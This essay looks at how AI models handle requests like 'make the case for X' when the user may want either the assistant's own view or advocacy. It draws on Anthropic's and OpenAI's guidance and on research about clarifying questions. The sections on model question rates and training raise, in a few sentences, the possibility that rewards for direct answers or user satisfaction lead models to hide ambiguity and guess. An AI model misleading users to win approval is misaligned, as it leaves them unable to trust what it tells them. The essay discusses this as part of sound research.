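# Clarifying questions and default interpretations when a request's frame is unclear

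## What an unclear frame is and what an assistant can do about it

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for an argument, often in the form "make the case for X". When an editor says this to a columnist or a teacher says it to a pupil, the setting usually makes clear what to produce. A chat window provides much less context, so an assistant may not know whether the user wants its own opinion or advocacy.

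People who ask an assistant to "make the case for a four-day working week" may want different things. The owner of a small firm who is thinking of trying the idea might want the assistant's own judgement, with reasons. A student who has never met a supporter of the idea might want to know the best case its supporters have. An employee might want a memo to persuade his manager. A committed sceptic might want to test her scepticism against the strongest opposing argument.

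Of these people, only the firm's owner needs an answer that could recommend against the four-day week. The student, the employee and the sceptic all need a text arguing for it, whatever the assistant would conclude if asked directly.

### Frames, assertions and performances

A *frame* is what a text counts as for its reader, such as the writer's own view, an advocate's brief, or a piece of fiction. A request has an *unclear frame* when its wording and context don't show whether the user wants the assistant's own view or a performance.

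*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models, distinguishes sincere from performative assertions. A *sincere assertion* is a first-person claim that something is true. A *performative assertion* is one that both parties know does not directly express the speaker's own views. Anthropic's examples include brainstorming, finding counterarguments and writing a persuasive essay at the user's request. Honesty norms cover only sincere assertions, so Claude does not lie when it writes the essay, though it may add a caveat. Similarly, a *performance* is text that an assistant writes on request and that both sides understand is not its own view.

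OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the corresponding document for the models behind ChatGPT, reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In its example, a user wants invented government statistics for a satirical news story. OpenAI comments that supplying them is not lying, because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. Such acts are common in ordinary speech. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a paper on assertion in language models, counts reading aloud and teasing as non-assertive because speakers don't present the content as their own claim. The norms for these acts can permit a false sentence.

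The two companies' tests agree about the persuasive essay, but they can give different results when the frame is unclear. Suppose the firm's owner asks the assistant to "make the case" for the four-day week, then takes the brief as a recommendation. By Anthropic's definition, the brief is not a performance, because both parties must know that a text is a performance and she does not. The brief is not a sincere assertion either if the assistant never set out to state a view, so it falls into neither class. Whether she had a *reasonable* expectation of getting the assistant's real opinion is debatable, given how she worded the request.

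Some philosophers doubt that chatbots can assert anything. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) discusses Butlin and Viebahn's argument that an agent can make assertions only if others can sanction it for breaking the norms of assertion, and that current chatbots cannot be sanctioned in this way. The distinction between a view and a performance does not depend on this dispute, because it requires only that what an assistant says when asked which side it favours differs from what it says when assigned a side. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, measured the first directly. They showed a model both sides of a contested question, told it to choose one, repeated this six times, and treated the side it favoured as its position. They add that "position" refers to this behaviour and not to a belief, which seems suitably cautious.

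### Clear requests and unclear ones

Some wordings make the frame clear. A user who writes "Write the affirmative speech for my debate" is asking for a genre in which speakers argue the side they were assigned. A user who writes "What do you think I should do?" is explicitly asking for the assistant's judgement. Context can also make the frame clear. Anthropic notes that if a user asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain the card without claiming that tarot predicts anything, since both can see that the answer stays within the practice, and the user can still ask about the practice itself.

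Other wordings settle much less:

- "Convince me that X" could be a challenge from someone who enjoys an argument, or a plea from someone who badly wants X to be true.
- "Why is X the best option?" takes for granted that X is best. An assistant that simply lists the merits of X has accepted the premise without saying so.
- "Tell me why I should do X" sounds like a request for advice, but a person who has already decided may type it to keep up her resolve.

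"Make the case for X" is also ambiguous. It suggests advocacy, since lawyers and campaigners make cases, but people also use it when they want to know whether there is a case for X.

How an assistant reads such a request matters, because current models behave very differently in different frames. Pradhan and colleagues put 220 contested questions to six models in several wordings. In one, the user asked for the strongest good-faith argument for a given side. In another, the user mentioned leaning towards that side and asked for help thinking the question through. They ran each wording once for each side of every question, and two other models scored each answer from −4 to +4 according to the side it supported. Half the gap between the scores for the two sides measures how far the answers followed the user. A model that argued at full strength for whichever side the user named would get 4.

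The six models averaged 3.87 when the user asked for an argument, but their scores varied widely when the user stated a leaning and asked for help. On public policy, Ministral 14B still scored 3.04, mostly backing whatever the user already thought. Grok 4.6 scored 1.41 and tended to argue for its own side. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.67, largely because it reached no verdict in almost nine out of ten replies. Rewording the questions to make the decision the user's own lowered the average score across models and subjects by about another half point.

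The bare phrase "make the case for X" falls somewhere between these wordings, and Pradhan and colleagues did not test it. Their request for an argument specified the first person, in the voice of someone who genuinely holds the view, so nobody could mistake it for a question about the model's opinion. An assistant's response to the shorter phrase depends on its *default interpretation*, the reading it acts on when nothing in the request or context decides between readings. Every assistant that answers such requests has one, whether or not its makers chose it. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) observes that language models often give a single answer to an ambiguous request, which commits them to one interpretation without mentioning the others.

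### How this differs from ordinary ambiguity

Most research on ambiguous requests concerns a different kind of case. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for popular colleges in Rochester, which could mean the city in New York or the one in Minnesota. If the assistant guesses wrong, the user sees colleges from the wrong state in the first line and says so.

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a test of when models ask for missing information, sorts ambiguities into five broad groups: language, intent, context, shared knowledge and the interaction itself. Its examples include a question about "the seal", a request for help writing a report, and a request for a good movie. None of its categories covers whether the user wants the assistant's own view or a performance. The nearest is a vague or incomplete goal, as in the report request, which lacks a subject. "Make the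 case for a four-day working week" has a definite subject but leaves open whose view the answer should give.

Luo and colleagues treat clarification as filling slots. A travel request might have slots for destination, budget and time, and the assistant should stop asking once it has filled every required slot and no entries conflict. One could add a slot for the frame, but the assistant might give exactly the same response with the wrong frame as with the right one, whereas a wrong budget leads it to suggest a hotel the user can't afford.

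Suppose the assistant replies that a shorter week gives staff time to recover, that tired people make mistakes, and that firms offering the extra day off find it easier to recruit. If this is the assistant's judgement, it implies that the assistant has considered the objections and found that the benefits outweigh them, and the firm's owner may reasonably give that some weight in her decision. If it is a brief for one side, it implies only that supporters make these arguments, and the objections are missing because nobody asked for them. The owner can then learn from it what to look into, but she can't infer that the benefits outweigh the objections.

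*The Polite Liar* (2025) applies J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts to chatbots. It separates the utterance, the act the speaker performs in making it (such as asserting), and the effect on the hearer (such as getting the user to rely on the claim). In the Rochester case a wrong guess changes the utterance, but when the frame is unclear, the same utterance can be a different act, which changes how much the hearer is entitled to rely on it.

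Pradhan and colleagues showed how little of the frame may survive in the text. They gave two classifier models the question and the answer but not the request, and asked whether the answer stated a view as the answering model's own. Both classifiers labeled 99% of the answers that argued an assigned side as doing so. That figure overstates the point for ordinary use, because the prompt had told the answering models to write as true believers and the classifiers were language models, not people. Still, the result fits the employee's memo quite well, since his manager will see the memo but not the request.

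People who hear the same words at the same moment can understand them differently. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) describes three friends who go climbing together, one of whom, Bella, is always fifteen minutes late. Moritz announces that they will meet at 16.15. Kin, who has discussed the problem with him, understands that he means 16.30, but Bella doesn't. The paper defines an act as honest towards someone insofar as it gives that person objective reasons to trust the speaker to cooperate in the purpose of the exchange. By this definition, Moritz's announcement is honest towards Kin but dishonest towards Bella.

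Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also argue that a speaker's social role helps to fix that purpose. A lawyer who stays silent in court about facts that hurt her client is not dishonest as a lawyer, though the same silence could be dishonest elsewhere. A teacher who privately rejects evolution can teach it honestly, because the class is there to learn the science and not her beliefs. An AI assistant has no such settled role. People use it as a research assistant, a friend, a legal adviser and a therapist, sometimes in one conversation, so the assistant and the user may have different ideas of what the exchange is for.

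They take this as a reason to specify the assistant's role before training it to be honest. That may be right for the hardest cases, but an assistant can often clarify the frame in the answer itself. In a courtroom, everyone knows from the setting how to take the lawyer's speech. Without such a setting, the assistant can use a *frame marker*, a phrase that identifies the answer's frame, such as "the case supporters would make is".

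### Three examples

The difficulty varies a good deal with the subject, as three requests show.

The request "Make the case for a four-day working week" concerns a policy on which informed people disagree. The policy has real defenders, and an assistant can report their arguments without inventing any. An assistant might favour or oppose the policy, and a fair-minded user could accept either answer.

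"Make the case for me quitting my job" concerns a personal decision. The assistant has no existing arguments for this user's resignation to report, so if it argues the case as a performance, it has to make up the arguments from whatever the user has said. It probably doesn't know about the user's savings, children or manager. The user may want advice, or may have already resigned and want help explaining it to a spouse.

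Suppose a user writes, "Make the case for bed rest for back pain." The evidence is against bed rest for ordinary back pain, and staying active works better. An assistant that gives its own view will therefore have to contradict the request. It can still argue for bed rest as a performance, which a medical student might find useful, but the argument will mislead anyone who takes it as advice.

### Four policies and two costs

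An assistant can respond to an unclear frame in one of four ways. It can ask a *clarifying question* about what the request meant, before or after giving a first answer. It can treat the request as a performance and write the best case for the position. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a set of standing instructions for one Claude model, directs this for requests to "argue for" a position. The assistant can also give its own view, even if it thinks the position is wrong. Or it can answer immediately using the most likely reading and say which reading it chose, so that the user can ask for the other.

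Asking about the frame is a fairly ordinary thing for an assistant to do. In an exchange in Language Log's *Claude's Declaration of Independence*, Claude offered the user several comic pieces or "a straight, non-parody piece" on AI autonomy, and asked which sounded good. The user chose the straight piece in one line.

Each policy has drawbacks, which are of two kinds. *Friction* is the time, effort and annoyance that a question, a caveat or an unwanted answer causes the user. The student with a debate tomorrow experiences it when she has to confirm that she wants a one-sided speech, or delete a paragraph of objections from the end of it. *Misleading risk* is the chance that a reader mistakes a performance for the assistant's judgement, multiplied by the harm that would result. This risk is easy to overlook because the reader may never notice the mistake.

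Misleading risk is the likelihood of a misreading multiplied by the harm it causes, so it can be large even when few people misread the answer. Suppose that one reader in twenty misreads the answer to each of the three requests. Misreading the answer about the four-day week usually leads to a somewhat lopsided opinion about labour policy. Misreading the one about bed rest usually leads to a longer spell of back pain, and misreading the one about the resignation may leave a household without an income. Friction varies much less with the subject, because a question about a resignation takes about as long to answer as a question about a debate speech.

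## The case for asking first, and what asking costs

Of the four policies, only asking gets the missing information from the person who has it. An assistant may know a great deal about four-day weeks, labour law and small firms and still not know whether this user wants a recommendation or a brief, because that depends on her purposes. It can't find the answer by thinking harder about the four-day week or by looking it up.

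### Why a question can be worth asking

Users can usually answer a question about the frame quickly. "Make the case for X" has only a few plausible readings, and the user can choose between them in a couple of words. A request to plan a holiday, by contrast, might need dates, a budget and the children's ages before the assistant can do anything useful.

Asking first prevents an *undetected misreading*, a wrong guess about the frame that the user does not notice and so cannot correct. This happens when the firm's owner mistakes a brief for a recommendation, because nothing in the answer prompts her to complain. The usual defence of guessing, that the user can correct a wrong guess, holds for the colleges in Rochester but not in her case.

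Asking also tells both parties what kind of answer is coming, which a correct guess may not do. Under Anthropic's definition, a text counts as a performance only if both parties know that it is one. If the assistant asks the owner whether she wants its opinion or the supporters' case, and she picks the supporters' case, they both know what the next message is. If the assistant had guessed correctly without asking, she might still have come to read the supporters' case as advice.

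The protection covers only the person who answers, however. It does nothing for the manager who later reads the employee's memo.

### Good and bad questions

How much the user gains depends heavily on the wording. Here are two ways of asking about each of the three running examples.

| Request | Open question | Either-or question |
|---|---|---|
| Make the case for a four-day working week | What do you mean by "make the case"? | Do you want the argument its supporters would make, or my own view of whether it's a good idea? |
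| Make the case for me quitting my job | Can you tell me more about your situation? | Are you still deciding, or have you decided and want help explaining it? |
| Make the case for bed rest for back pain | Why do you want to know? | Staying active usually works better than bed rest. Are you deciding what to do about a bad back, or do you need the argument for an exercise? |

The open questions leave the user to work out what was unclear. Someone who typed "make the case" probably thought the phrase was clear, so she can't tell from "What do you mean?" what the difficulty is. She may reply by explaining what a four-day week is. The either-or version lists the two possible answers, and she can recognise the one she wants even if she had never thought about the distinction.

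The question about the resignation asks about something the user knows, whether they have already handed in their notice, and the frame follows from the answer. "Would you like a sincere assertion or a performance?" would be more exact, but few people think about their jobs in those terms.

When a user asks about bed rest, the assistant can mention in its clarifying question that staying active usually works better, so that a user who never replies has still read the most important fact. The assistant should also word the options neutrally. "Do you want a one-sided argument or an honest assessment?" makes the first option sound slightly shameful, although a student preparing for a debate has good reason to want it.

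### How people handle the same problem

Conversation would be very slow if people asked about every ambiguity, but it would break down if they never asked. Psychologists and linguists have studied how speakers avoid both problems.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a Collaborative Process*, had pairs of students arrange abstract figures in the same order without seeing each other's figures. One student described each figure, and the other could ask about the description. The describers used about 41 words per figure at first but only about eight by the sixth round, because the pairs had settled on shared names. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concluded that speakers try to minimise the two people's combined work. A speaker can therefore sensibly offer a rough description and let the listener ask, since a perfect description might take the speaker more effort than clarifying a rough one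 would take both of them.

By that reasoning, a user who types a vague request is not being careless, because she may be relying on the assistant to ask for any details it needs, as she would rely on a colleague. An assistant that never asks fails to do its part.

*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse et al., 2015) compared informal conversation in twelve languages from eight language families. Listeners signalled a problem about once every 1.4 minutes on average. In every language, they either gave an open signal such as "Huh?", asked about one part of what they heard ("Who?"), or offered an interpretation for the speaker to confirm ("You mean your sister?"). They tended to choose the most specific of these they could manage. On average, the query and its answer together were no longer than the utterance they repaired.

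This supports the either-or question fairly directly. An assistant that has narrowed a request to two readings can name them. Asking "What do you mean?" instead understates how much it has understood and leaves the user with more to do. The finding on length is also a useful standard. A user who types nine words should not have to read a paragraph and write another to get started.

These results may not carry over to typed chat. Spoken queries take little effort because the other person is present and can answer in under a second. In a typed chat, the user has to read the question, write an answer and wait again. Clark and Brennan (1991) argued in *Grounding in Communication* that the effort of formulating and producing a message, and the time spent waiting for one, vary with the medium, and that people change how they reach understanding accordingly. Also, most of the repairs that Dingemanse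 and colleagues recorded concerned what somebody had said or whom they meant. People sometimes ask about frames too ("Are you serious?"), but the study did not count those questions separately.

Humans don't ask about everything they find ambiguous. *Referential Ambiguity and Clarification Requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) compared people and language models on Minecraft dialogues in which one player tells another what to build. The human builders hardly ever asked which object an ambiguous phrase referred to, but asked much more often when they were unsure about the task. The models instead asked more questions about reference and fewer about the task, and the overall correlation between human and model questions was low. Prompting the models to reason first made their questions more frequent and more relevant.

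The human builders probably guessed where to put a block because they would soon hear about a mistake. Guessing works well when mistakes are noticed quickly. An unclear frame leaves open what the whole exchange is supposed to produce, so it is more like uncertainty about the task, which the builders did ask about.

Logs of real conversations provide similar evidence. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) analysed three collections of dialogues, including records from Bing Chat and the public WildChat archive. Language models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification. Early misunderstandings also predicted later breakdowns, although some conversations may have been difficult from the start.

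### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) includes a guideline on stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions. Under this guideline, an assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, because it rarely knows everything about a user's intent. It should first look for the missing information in context or in trusted sources such as files and the web. If it is still unsure, it may ask, state its assumptions, make an informed guess, or say how more information would improve the answer, in any combination.

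OpenAI's guideline is that the assistant should usually "take a stab at fulfilling the request" and mention what else would help, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the task is too ambiguous or difficult. OpenAI warns that trivial questions waste the user's time, and that the assistant may do better to state an assumption the user can correct. Its examples of harmful assumptions include sending an ex a text meant for a spouse. The guideline has the lowest level of authority in the document, so a developer or user can override it just by the way they use the assistant.

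Three of OpenAI's examples mark out the territory:

- A user wants help writing a Valentine's card to her husband. The assistant should ask about tone and about any memories she wants to include. A generic card "would not really advance the conversation".
- For the question about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for New York and mention that the user may have meant another Rochester. Asking which one first counts as a violation.
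- A user asks who is on the Giants' roster. There are Giants in San Francisco, New York and Tokyo, playing two different sports. The assistant should ask which team, unless it remembers that the user follows one of them. Guessing without any context counts as a violation.

The card and the colleges are easy to tell apart, since a generic card is nearly worthless but a list of colleges in the likelier city is not. The Giants are harder to separate from Rochester, because both names can refer to more than one thing and the user would notice a wrong guess. The difference may be that one Rochester is a much likelier guess while no Giants team stands out, or that a full roster is long and useless to a fan of another team. OpenAI also allows a comprehensive answer instead of a question about the Giants.

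None of the three concerns a frame. The nearest case in the *Model Spec* comes from a guideline on pointing out possible misalignments between what the user is doing and what the user wants. A user writes, "So you know how the Earth is flat?" Before it knows why the user said this, the assistant should say that scientists agree the Earth is roughly a sphere. It should then ask, "Why do you ask?" The reply will show whether the user believes the Earth is flat, is joking or has met somebody who believes it.

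"Make the case for a four-day working week" is like the Rochester example if most people who type it want the supporters' arguments. In that case, the assistant should write them and mention the alternative. "Make the case for me quitting my job" is closer to the Valentine's card, because an argument written without knowing about the user's job, savings or family would be as generic as a card to "My Dearest [Husband's Name]". In an OpenAI example about resignation, a user who is sick of her job wants help with a letter because she is quitting tomorrow. The assistant already knows from earlier conversations that she is saving for a home, so it raises that before drafting anything and doesn't need to ask.

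All this comes from the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised it in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries of those revisions don't mention the guideline on clarifying questions, though both mention other small edits. The August revision clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to requests such as "Why is X the best option?"

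Anthropic leans further towards answering. In its 9 November 2026 standing instructions for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says Claude should try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification, and should avoid asking more than one question in a response. The September instructions in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contain the same preference but not the one-question limit.

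*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) quotes an earlier, more explicit passage from April on when Claude should act and when it should ask for clarification. According to the passage, a user who leaves minor details open usually wants a reasonable attempt now, "not to be interviewed first". Claude was to ask at the start only if it could not answer without the missing information, as when a user refers to an attachment that isn't there, and to try its tools before asking the user. The November instructions for Opus 5 omit this passage but keep the general preference in a single sentence.

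Under the April wording, much depended on what counts as a minor detail. How far the user should rely on everything in an answer depends on the frame, and in that respect the frame matters more than most details people leave out. It looks minor because, unlike a missing attachment, an unknown frame doesn't prevent the assistant from producing a complete answer.

Anthropic makes an exception to answering first when somebody asks about an over-the-counter medicine for a child without giving the child's age or weight. Claude then asks for both. Anthropic's reason is that a small dosing error can seriously harm an infant or toddler. This case also resembles the misread brief, because a parent can't tell from the answer that the dose is wrong. By analogy, Claude should probably ask first, or at least make the most important point first, when a user in pain requests the case for bed rest.

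It is more usual to answer first and then ask. For example, if a user wants help deciding how to vote and has said nothing about her views, Claude gives a short neutral rundown and then asks what matters most to her. The rundown is useful whatever she replies, and it gives her something to react to. For the four-day week, the assistant can similarly set out the main arguments and then ask whether the user would like its own assessment. A first answer like this is harder to write for the resignation, because almost anything the assistant writes will sound like encouragement or discouragement.

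### When real users welcome questions

Most studies with real users come from search, and they suggest that people tolerate questions better than one might expect. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, put an experimental product search online that asked users questions. On average, people answered between 11 and 21 questions before they stopped, and between 66% and 84% found the system helpful. Most continued until they reached the product they were looking for, though some gave up because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant.

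These users had a definite target and could see each answer bring them closer to it. The person who wants a case for the four-day week expects an essay within seconds, so we can't infer much about her patience from the study's numbers. The study does weaken the general claim that people hate questions, since the ones some users disliked were irrelevant.

In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Aliannejadi, Kanoulas and colleagues (2023) varied the quality of the questions in a larger study of search. Good questions helped people find relevant information and made them more satisfied. Questions of low or middling quality did harm, and people might have been better off searching without any. An assistant that asks "Could you clarify?" by reflex would thus do worse than one that never asks.

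The best evidence from chat comes from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method for training assistants over whole conversations. In its user study, 201 people worked with assistants on pieces of writing. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. The time saving is more informative, since a more active assistant might well have slowed people down. However, the training changed much more than how often the model asked questions. The model also made suggestions, so we can't tell from the study how much of the benefit came from questions. Another limitation is that people writing a document with an assistant expect some back-and-forth.

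OpenAI's release notes contain some signs of friction, but no figures. In January 2026 the company shortened the time one of its models spends thinking, after observing that users prefer faster responses. In March it cut down on phrases such as "If you want…", which it called teaser-style. This is a problem for the advice to answer first and ask afterwards, because a useful offer at the end of an answer ("If you want my own view, just say so") looks like a teaser, and users who have learned to skip teasers will skip it too.

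None of these studies tested unclear frames with real users. Nobody has measured how many people who type "make the case for X" would welcome a clarifying question and how many would find it obtuse.

### How often models ask

Models almost never ask clarifying questions unless told to. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, of which 575 were ambiguous and 425 were clear. A typical ambiguous question is "Who played Annie?", since different actresses played her in the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. In one test, the models were just asked to answer, and another model checked whether each response contained a clarifying question. In a second test, the models were asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous.

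When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, nine of the ten models recognised more than half of the ambiguous ones, but when answering them, the models asked for clarification on only 0.2% to 4.9%. GPT-4o flagged 80% as ambiguous and asked for clarification on about 0.5%. Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing". They suggest that models learned in training not to mention ambiguity because human raters reward direct answers, but they did not test this explanation.

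The paper's figures also suggest that the models recognized ambiguity less reliably than the title implies. GPT-4o flagged 62% of the *clear* questions as ambiguous too. On average, the ten models flagged 62% of ambiguous questions and 49% of clear ones, which is only modestly better than flagging at random. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked more than any other model, asked slightly more often about clear questions (5.4%) than about ambiguous ones. At this level of accuracy, a model that asked about every question it flagged would annoy many people whose questions were already clear.

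Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often, reducing the average rate on ambiguous questions from about 1.2% to 0.4%. The passages could not reveal which Annie the user meant, but having material to answer from seems to make a question look answerable. If this carries over to frames, a model is less likely to ask a user what she wants when she includes an article on the four-day week with her request, even though the article doesn't reveal her purpose.

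The low rates should not be read as a simple failure. The models in the first test were following an instruction to answer. And for a question like the one about Annie, stating an assumption or listing all the actresses would often be better under the *Model Spec* than asking a question. All ten models are also well behind current ones.

Luo and colleagues tested longer exchanges with ClarifyMT-Bench, a set of 6,120 multi-turn dialogues in which six types of simulated user answer clarifying questions with varying degrees of cooperation. None of its categories of ambiguity covers frames. All ten models tended to answer too early, and they did worse as the dialogues grew longer. Results improved when a system used separate steps to detect what was missing, predict how the user would behave, track what it had learned and decide whether to ask again. Because the users were simulated, the benchmark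 can show that a model failed to ask for a missing fact, but not whether a person would have minded the question.

OpenAI tests how closely models follow its *Model Spec*. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 specific points in the document, with another model grading the responses. Overall compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The set covers every part of the document that concerns text, so it includes the guideline on clarifying questions. But with two or three conversations per point and no separate score for this guideline, the results don't show whether OpenAI's models ask when they should.

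AmbigQA and ClarifyMT-Bench test missing facts or details, and no established benchmark appears to test unclear frames. This is probably in part because building one would take much more work than writing more factual questions. AmbigQA pairs each ambiguous question with a list of more specific questions and their answers, about four on average, so a researcher can check whether the model recovered the one the user meant. To build the equivalent for frames, researchers would have to collect real requests for arguments, ask the people who wrote them what they had wanted, and check how those people understood the answers they got.

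### Training models to ask

If models ask too little because their training rewards immediate answers, one remedy is to reward what happens later in the conversation. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2025) tested this on factual questions. In ordinary preference training, a rater compares two responses without seeing later turns, and a direct answer tends to beat a question because it contains more information. Zhang and colleagues instead simulated a user with a particular interpretation in mind. The user replied to the clarifying question, the model gave its final answer, and the preference label depended on whether that answer suited the user. Repeating this for each interpretation shows whether a question works for all the different users who might have made the same request.

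The trained models matched the answers that different users wanted about 5% better than models trained with ordinary labels, by a standard measure of overlap. A version that could also choose not to ask was 3% more accurate than existing methods at judging when a question was necessary. The gains are modest, but they show that a model can learn to skip unnecessary questions as well as to ask useful ones.

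CollabLLM applies the same idea to longer tasks. Simulated users continue the conversation for several turns, and training rewards each response based on how the task turns out and how much effort the exchange took. In tests with simulated users and automatic judges, task performance was on average 18.5% higher than that of the comparison models. CollabLLM was also studied with 201 real people, which makes it better tested than most work in this area.

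Either method could in principle teach an assistant to ask about frames, but rewarding user satisfaction would undermine this. If a user wanted to know about the 1982 *Annie* and received the actress from 2014, the answer is wrong and the training can penalise it. But the firm's owner who mistakes a brief for a recommendation is satisfied, so a reward based on her satisfaction, whether she is real or simulated, teaches the model to guess. The designers would have to give each simulated user a frame at the outset and score whether she got the kind of answer she needed, regardless of how satisfied she was.

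### Friction, unsettled users and empty rooms

The most common objection to asking first is that it inconveniences every user but helps only a few. Suppose nineteen out of twenty users who type "make the case for a four-day working week" want the supporters' arguments. An assistant that always asks makes all nineteen answer a question to protect one from a fairly harmless mistake. I think the objection is right for requests like this, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are right to favor an immediate answer in their instructions. The objection is less clearly right for the resignation example, where misreadings are probably more common and do more harm.

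Better design can also reduce the effort a question takes to answer. In April 2026, Willison had Claude list its tools, which included one called ask_user_input_v0. If a tool like that lets the user choose an option with one tap, she can answer an either-or question with very little effort. The list also included tools for searching past conversations. An assistant that finds last night's chat about a debate tournament may not need to ask anything. OpenAI has tried another approach with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which can show a plan at the start so that the user can redirect it while it works. A line in the plan such as "I'll write this as supporters would argue it" lets her object, and she doesn't have to do anything if the guess is right.

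Some users also have no settled frame to report. Someone who types "make the case for me quitting my job" may want both encouragement and advice without noticing that they differ. If the assistant makes her choose, she will choose something, but that choice may not reflect what would help her. In a study by Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, users gave answers that contradicted the product they were looking for 12% to 17% of the time, even with plain facts about it in front of them. People are presumably no better at reporting their own half-formed purposes.

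A first answer can help an unsettled user more than a question can, because she may discover what she wanted by reading something she didn't want. If she reads three good arguments for leaving her job and feels dismayed, she has learned something that an either-or question would not have revealed. The assistant can also offer "or both" as an option, or ask about something she does know, such as whether she has another job lined up, which improves the answer in either frame. But a first answer can still mislead an unsettled user, and if anything she is more likely to take an argument as permission.

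Finally, there may be nobody to answer. A company might run a program overnight that uses an assistant to write a case for and against each of five hundred proposals. If the assistant responds to the first one with a question, the program will save the question as the answer. In a similar example from OpenAI, a developer wants Python code translated into JavaScript and will accept only code in return. Asking which environment the code will run in counts as a violation. In the approved response, the assistant assumes an environment and states the assumption in a comment at the top of the code.

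Long autonomous tasks raise the same issue less sharply, since there is a user to ask, but that person may be asleep. Anthropic advises developers who use Claude Fable 5, which can work for hours on its own, to include an instruction for ambiguous tasks: "When you have enough information to act, act." The model's report may also go to people who never saw the request. Asking the user a question would not have helped these readers, just as it would not have helped the employee's manager, so the report itself has to make clear whose view it gives.

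## The case for treating the request as a performance

An assistant that doesn't ask has to act on some reading of the request. Many people think it should choose advocacy, because they take "make the case for X" to mean that already. On this view, the frame was fairly clear from the start, and an assistant that wonders whether the user wants its opinion is overlooking the phrase's ordinary meaning.

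### Convention, demand and scale

People can "make the case for", "argue for" or "defend" a position whether or not they believe in it. A barrister makes the case for a client she doubts, and a debater argues for whichever side she drew. Someone who wants an opinion can just as easily type "Should I do X?" or "What do you think of X?", so if a user writes "make the case" instead, that is some evidence that she wants the argument.

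Treating the request as a performance also suits most of the people who might plausibly make it. Of the four people who might ask about the four-day week, only the firm's owner wants a judgement. The sceptic would do especially badly under any other policy, because an assistant that shares her doubts and argues only for what it believes can't give her the opposing argument. Still, without a count of real users, the claim that most of them want the argument is only a plausible guess.

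The remaining reason is scale. A columnist's opinion is one among many, but an assistant that gave its own opinion whenever somebody asked for an argument would give much the same opinion to millions of people, and its mistakes would mislead them in the same direction. Holders of this view object to an assistant pressing its opinions on people who asked for something else, whether or not those opinions are bad.

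One objection is that arguing on request influences people too. A user who leans towards X asks for the case for X, gets a good one, and leans further. But users choose which side to hear, so the influence doesn't move them all in one direction. This answers the worry about uniform influence fairly well, but it doesn't help the individual user who comes away more certain than she should be.

### Anthropic's rule

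The clearest published version of this policy is in the standing instructions that Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The rule covers requests to explain, discuss, argue for, defend or write persuasive content for a political, ethical, empirical or other position. Claude should assume that the user wants the strongest argument the position's supporters could offer and not its own opinion, however much it disagrees with them. It must present the argument as other people's and finish with opposing views. It may refuse a request as harmful only if the position is very extreme, such as one that endangers children.

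The instructions that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 on 9 November 2026 kept the rule word for word. By then the company had gone further on politicians and parties. If a user asks for a critique, a defence or a verdict on whether a politician is right, Claude should give the arguments that real critics or supporters make, followed by a few sentences for the other side. It should state settled facts plainly but add no verdict of its own on contested matters. On these subjects, Claude therefore passes on other people's arguments even when the user clearly asks for a judgement, as in "Is she right?"

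The argument from convention doesn't cover two of the verbs in the general rule, "explain" and "discuss". Neither is ordinarily a request for advocacy, and a pupil who answered "Discuss the view that firms should adopt a four-day week" with a one-sided essay would lose marks. Anthropic's reading is easier to defend for "explain", since explaining a position usually means setting out why people hold it.

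The rule also has a limited reach. As Willison (2026) notes, Anthropic publishes these instructions for its Claude website and mobile apps, but not for Claude Cowork or Claude Code. They also don't apply to products that developers build on Claude through its programming interface. A developer making a debate tutor therefore starts without the rule, but may not need it much, because in tests by Pradhan and colleagues, models from several companies argued an assigned side at close to full strength when the user plainly asked them to.

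### How the rule developed

Anthropic has changed its mind about how much to tell Claude. The main versions run as follows.

| Date | Model | Instruction on requests for one side |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | Help to express widely held views despite disagreeing, then discuss broader perspectives |
| July 2024 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Help to express widely held views regardless of Claude's own |
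| October 2024 | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Give the best hypothetical defence, and never ask the user a question |
| May to August 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | None |
| August 2025 to April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7 | Don't "reflexively" take it as a request for Claude's own views |
| September to November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 | Take it as a request for the defenders' best case |

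*The Claude 3 system prompt, explained* (Willison, 2024) quotes a thread by Amanda Askell of Anthropic that gives the earliest known wording. This wording told Claude to help but left open what the user wanted, so it was more a permission than an interpretation. It also applied only to views held by "a significant number of people", which would have included support for the four-day week but not one user's wish to resign.

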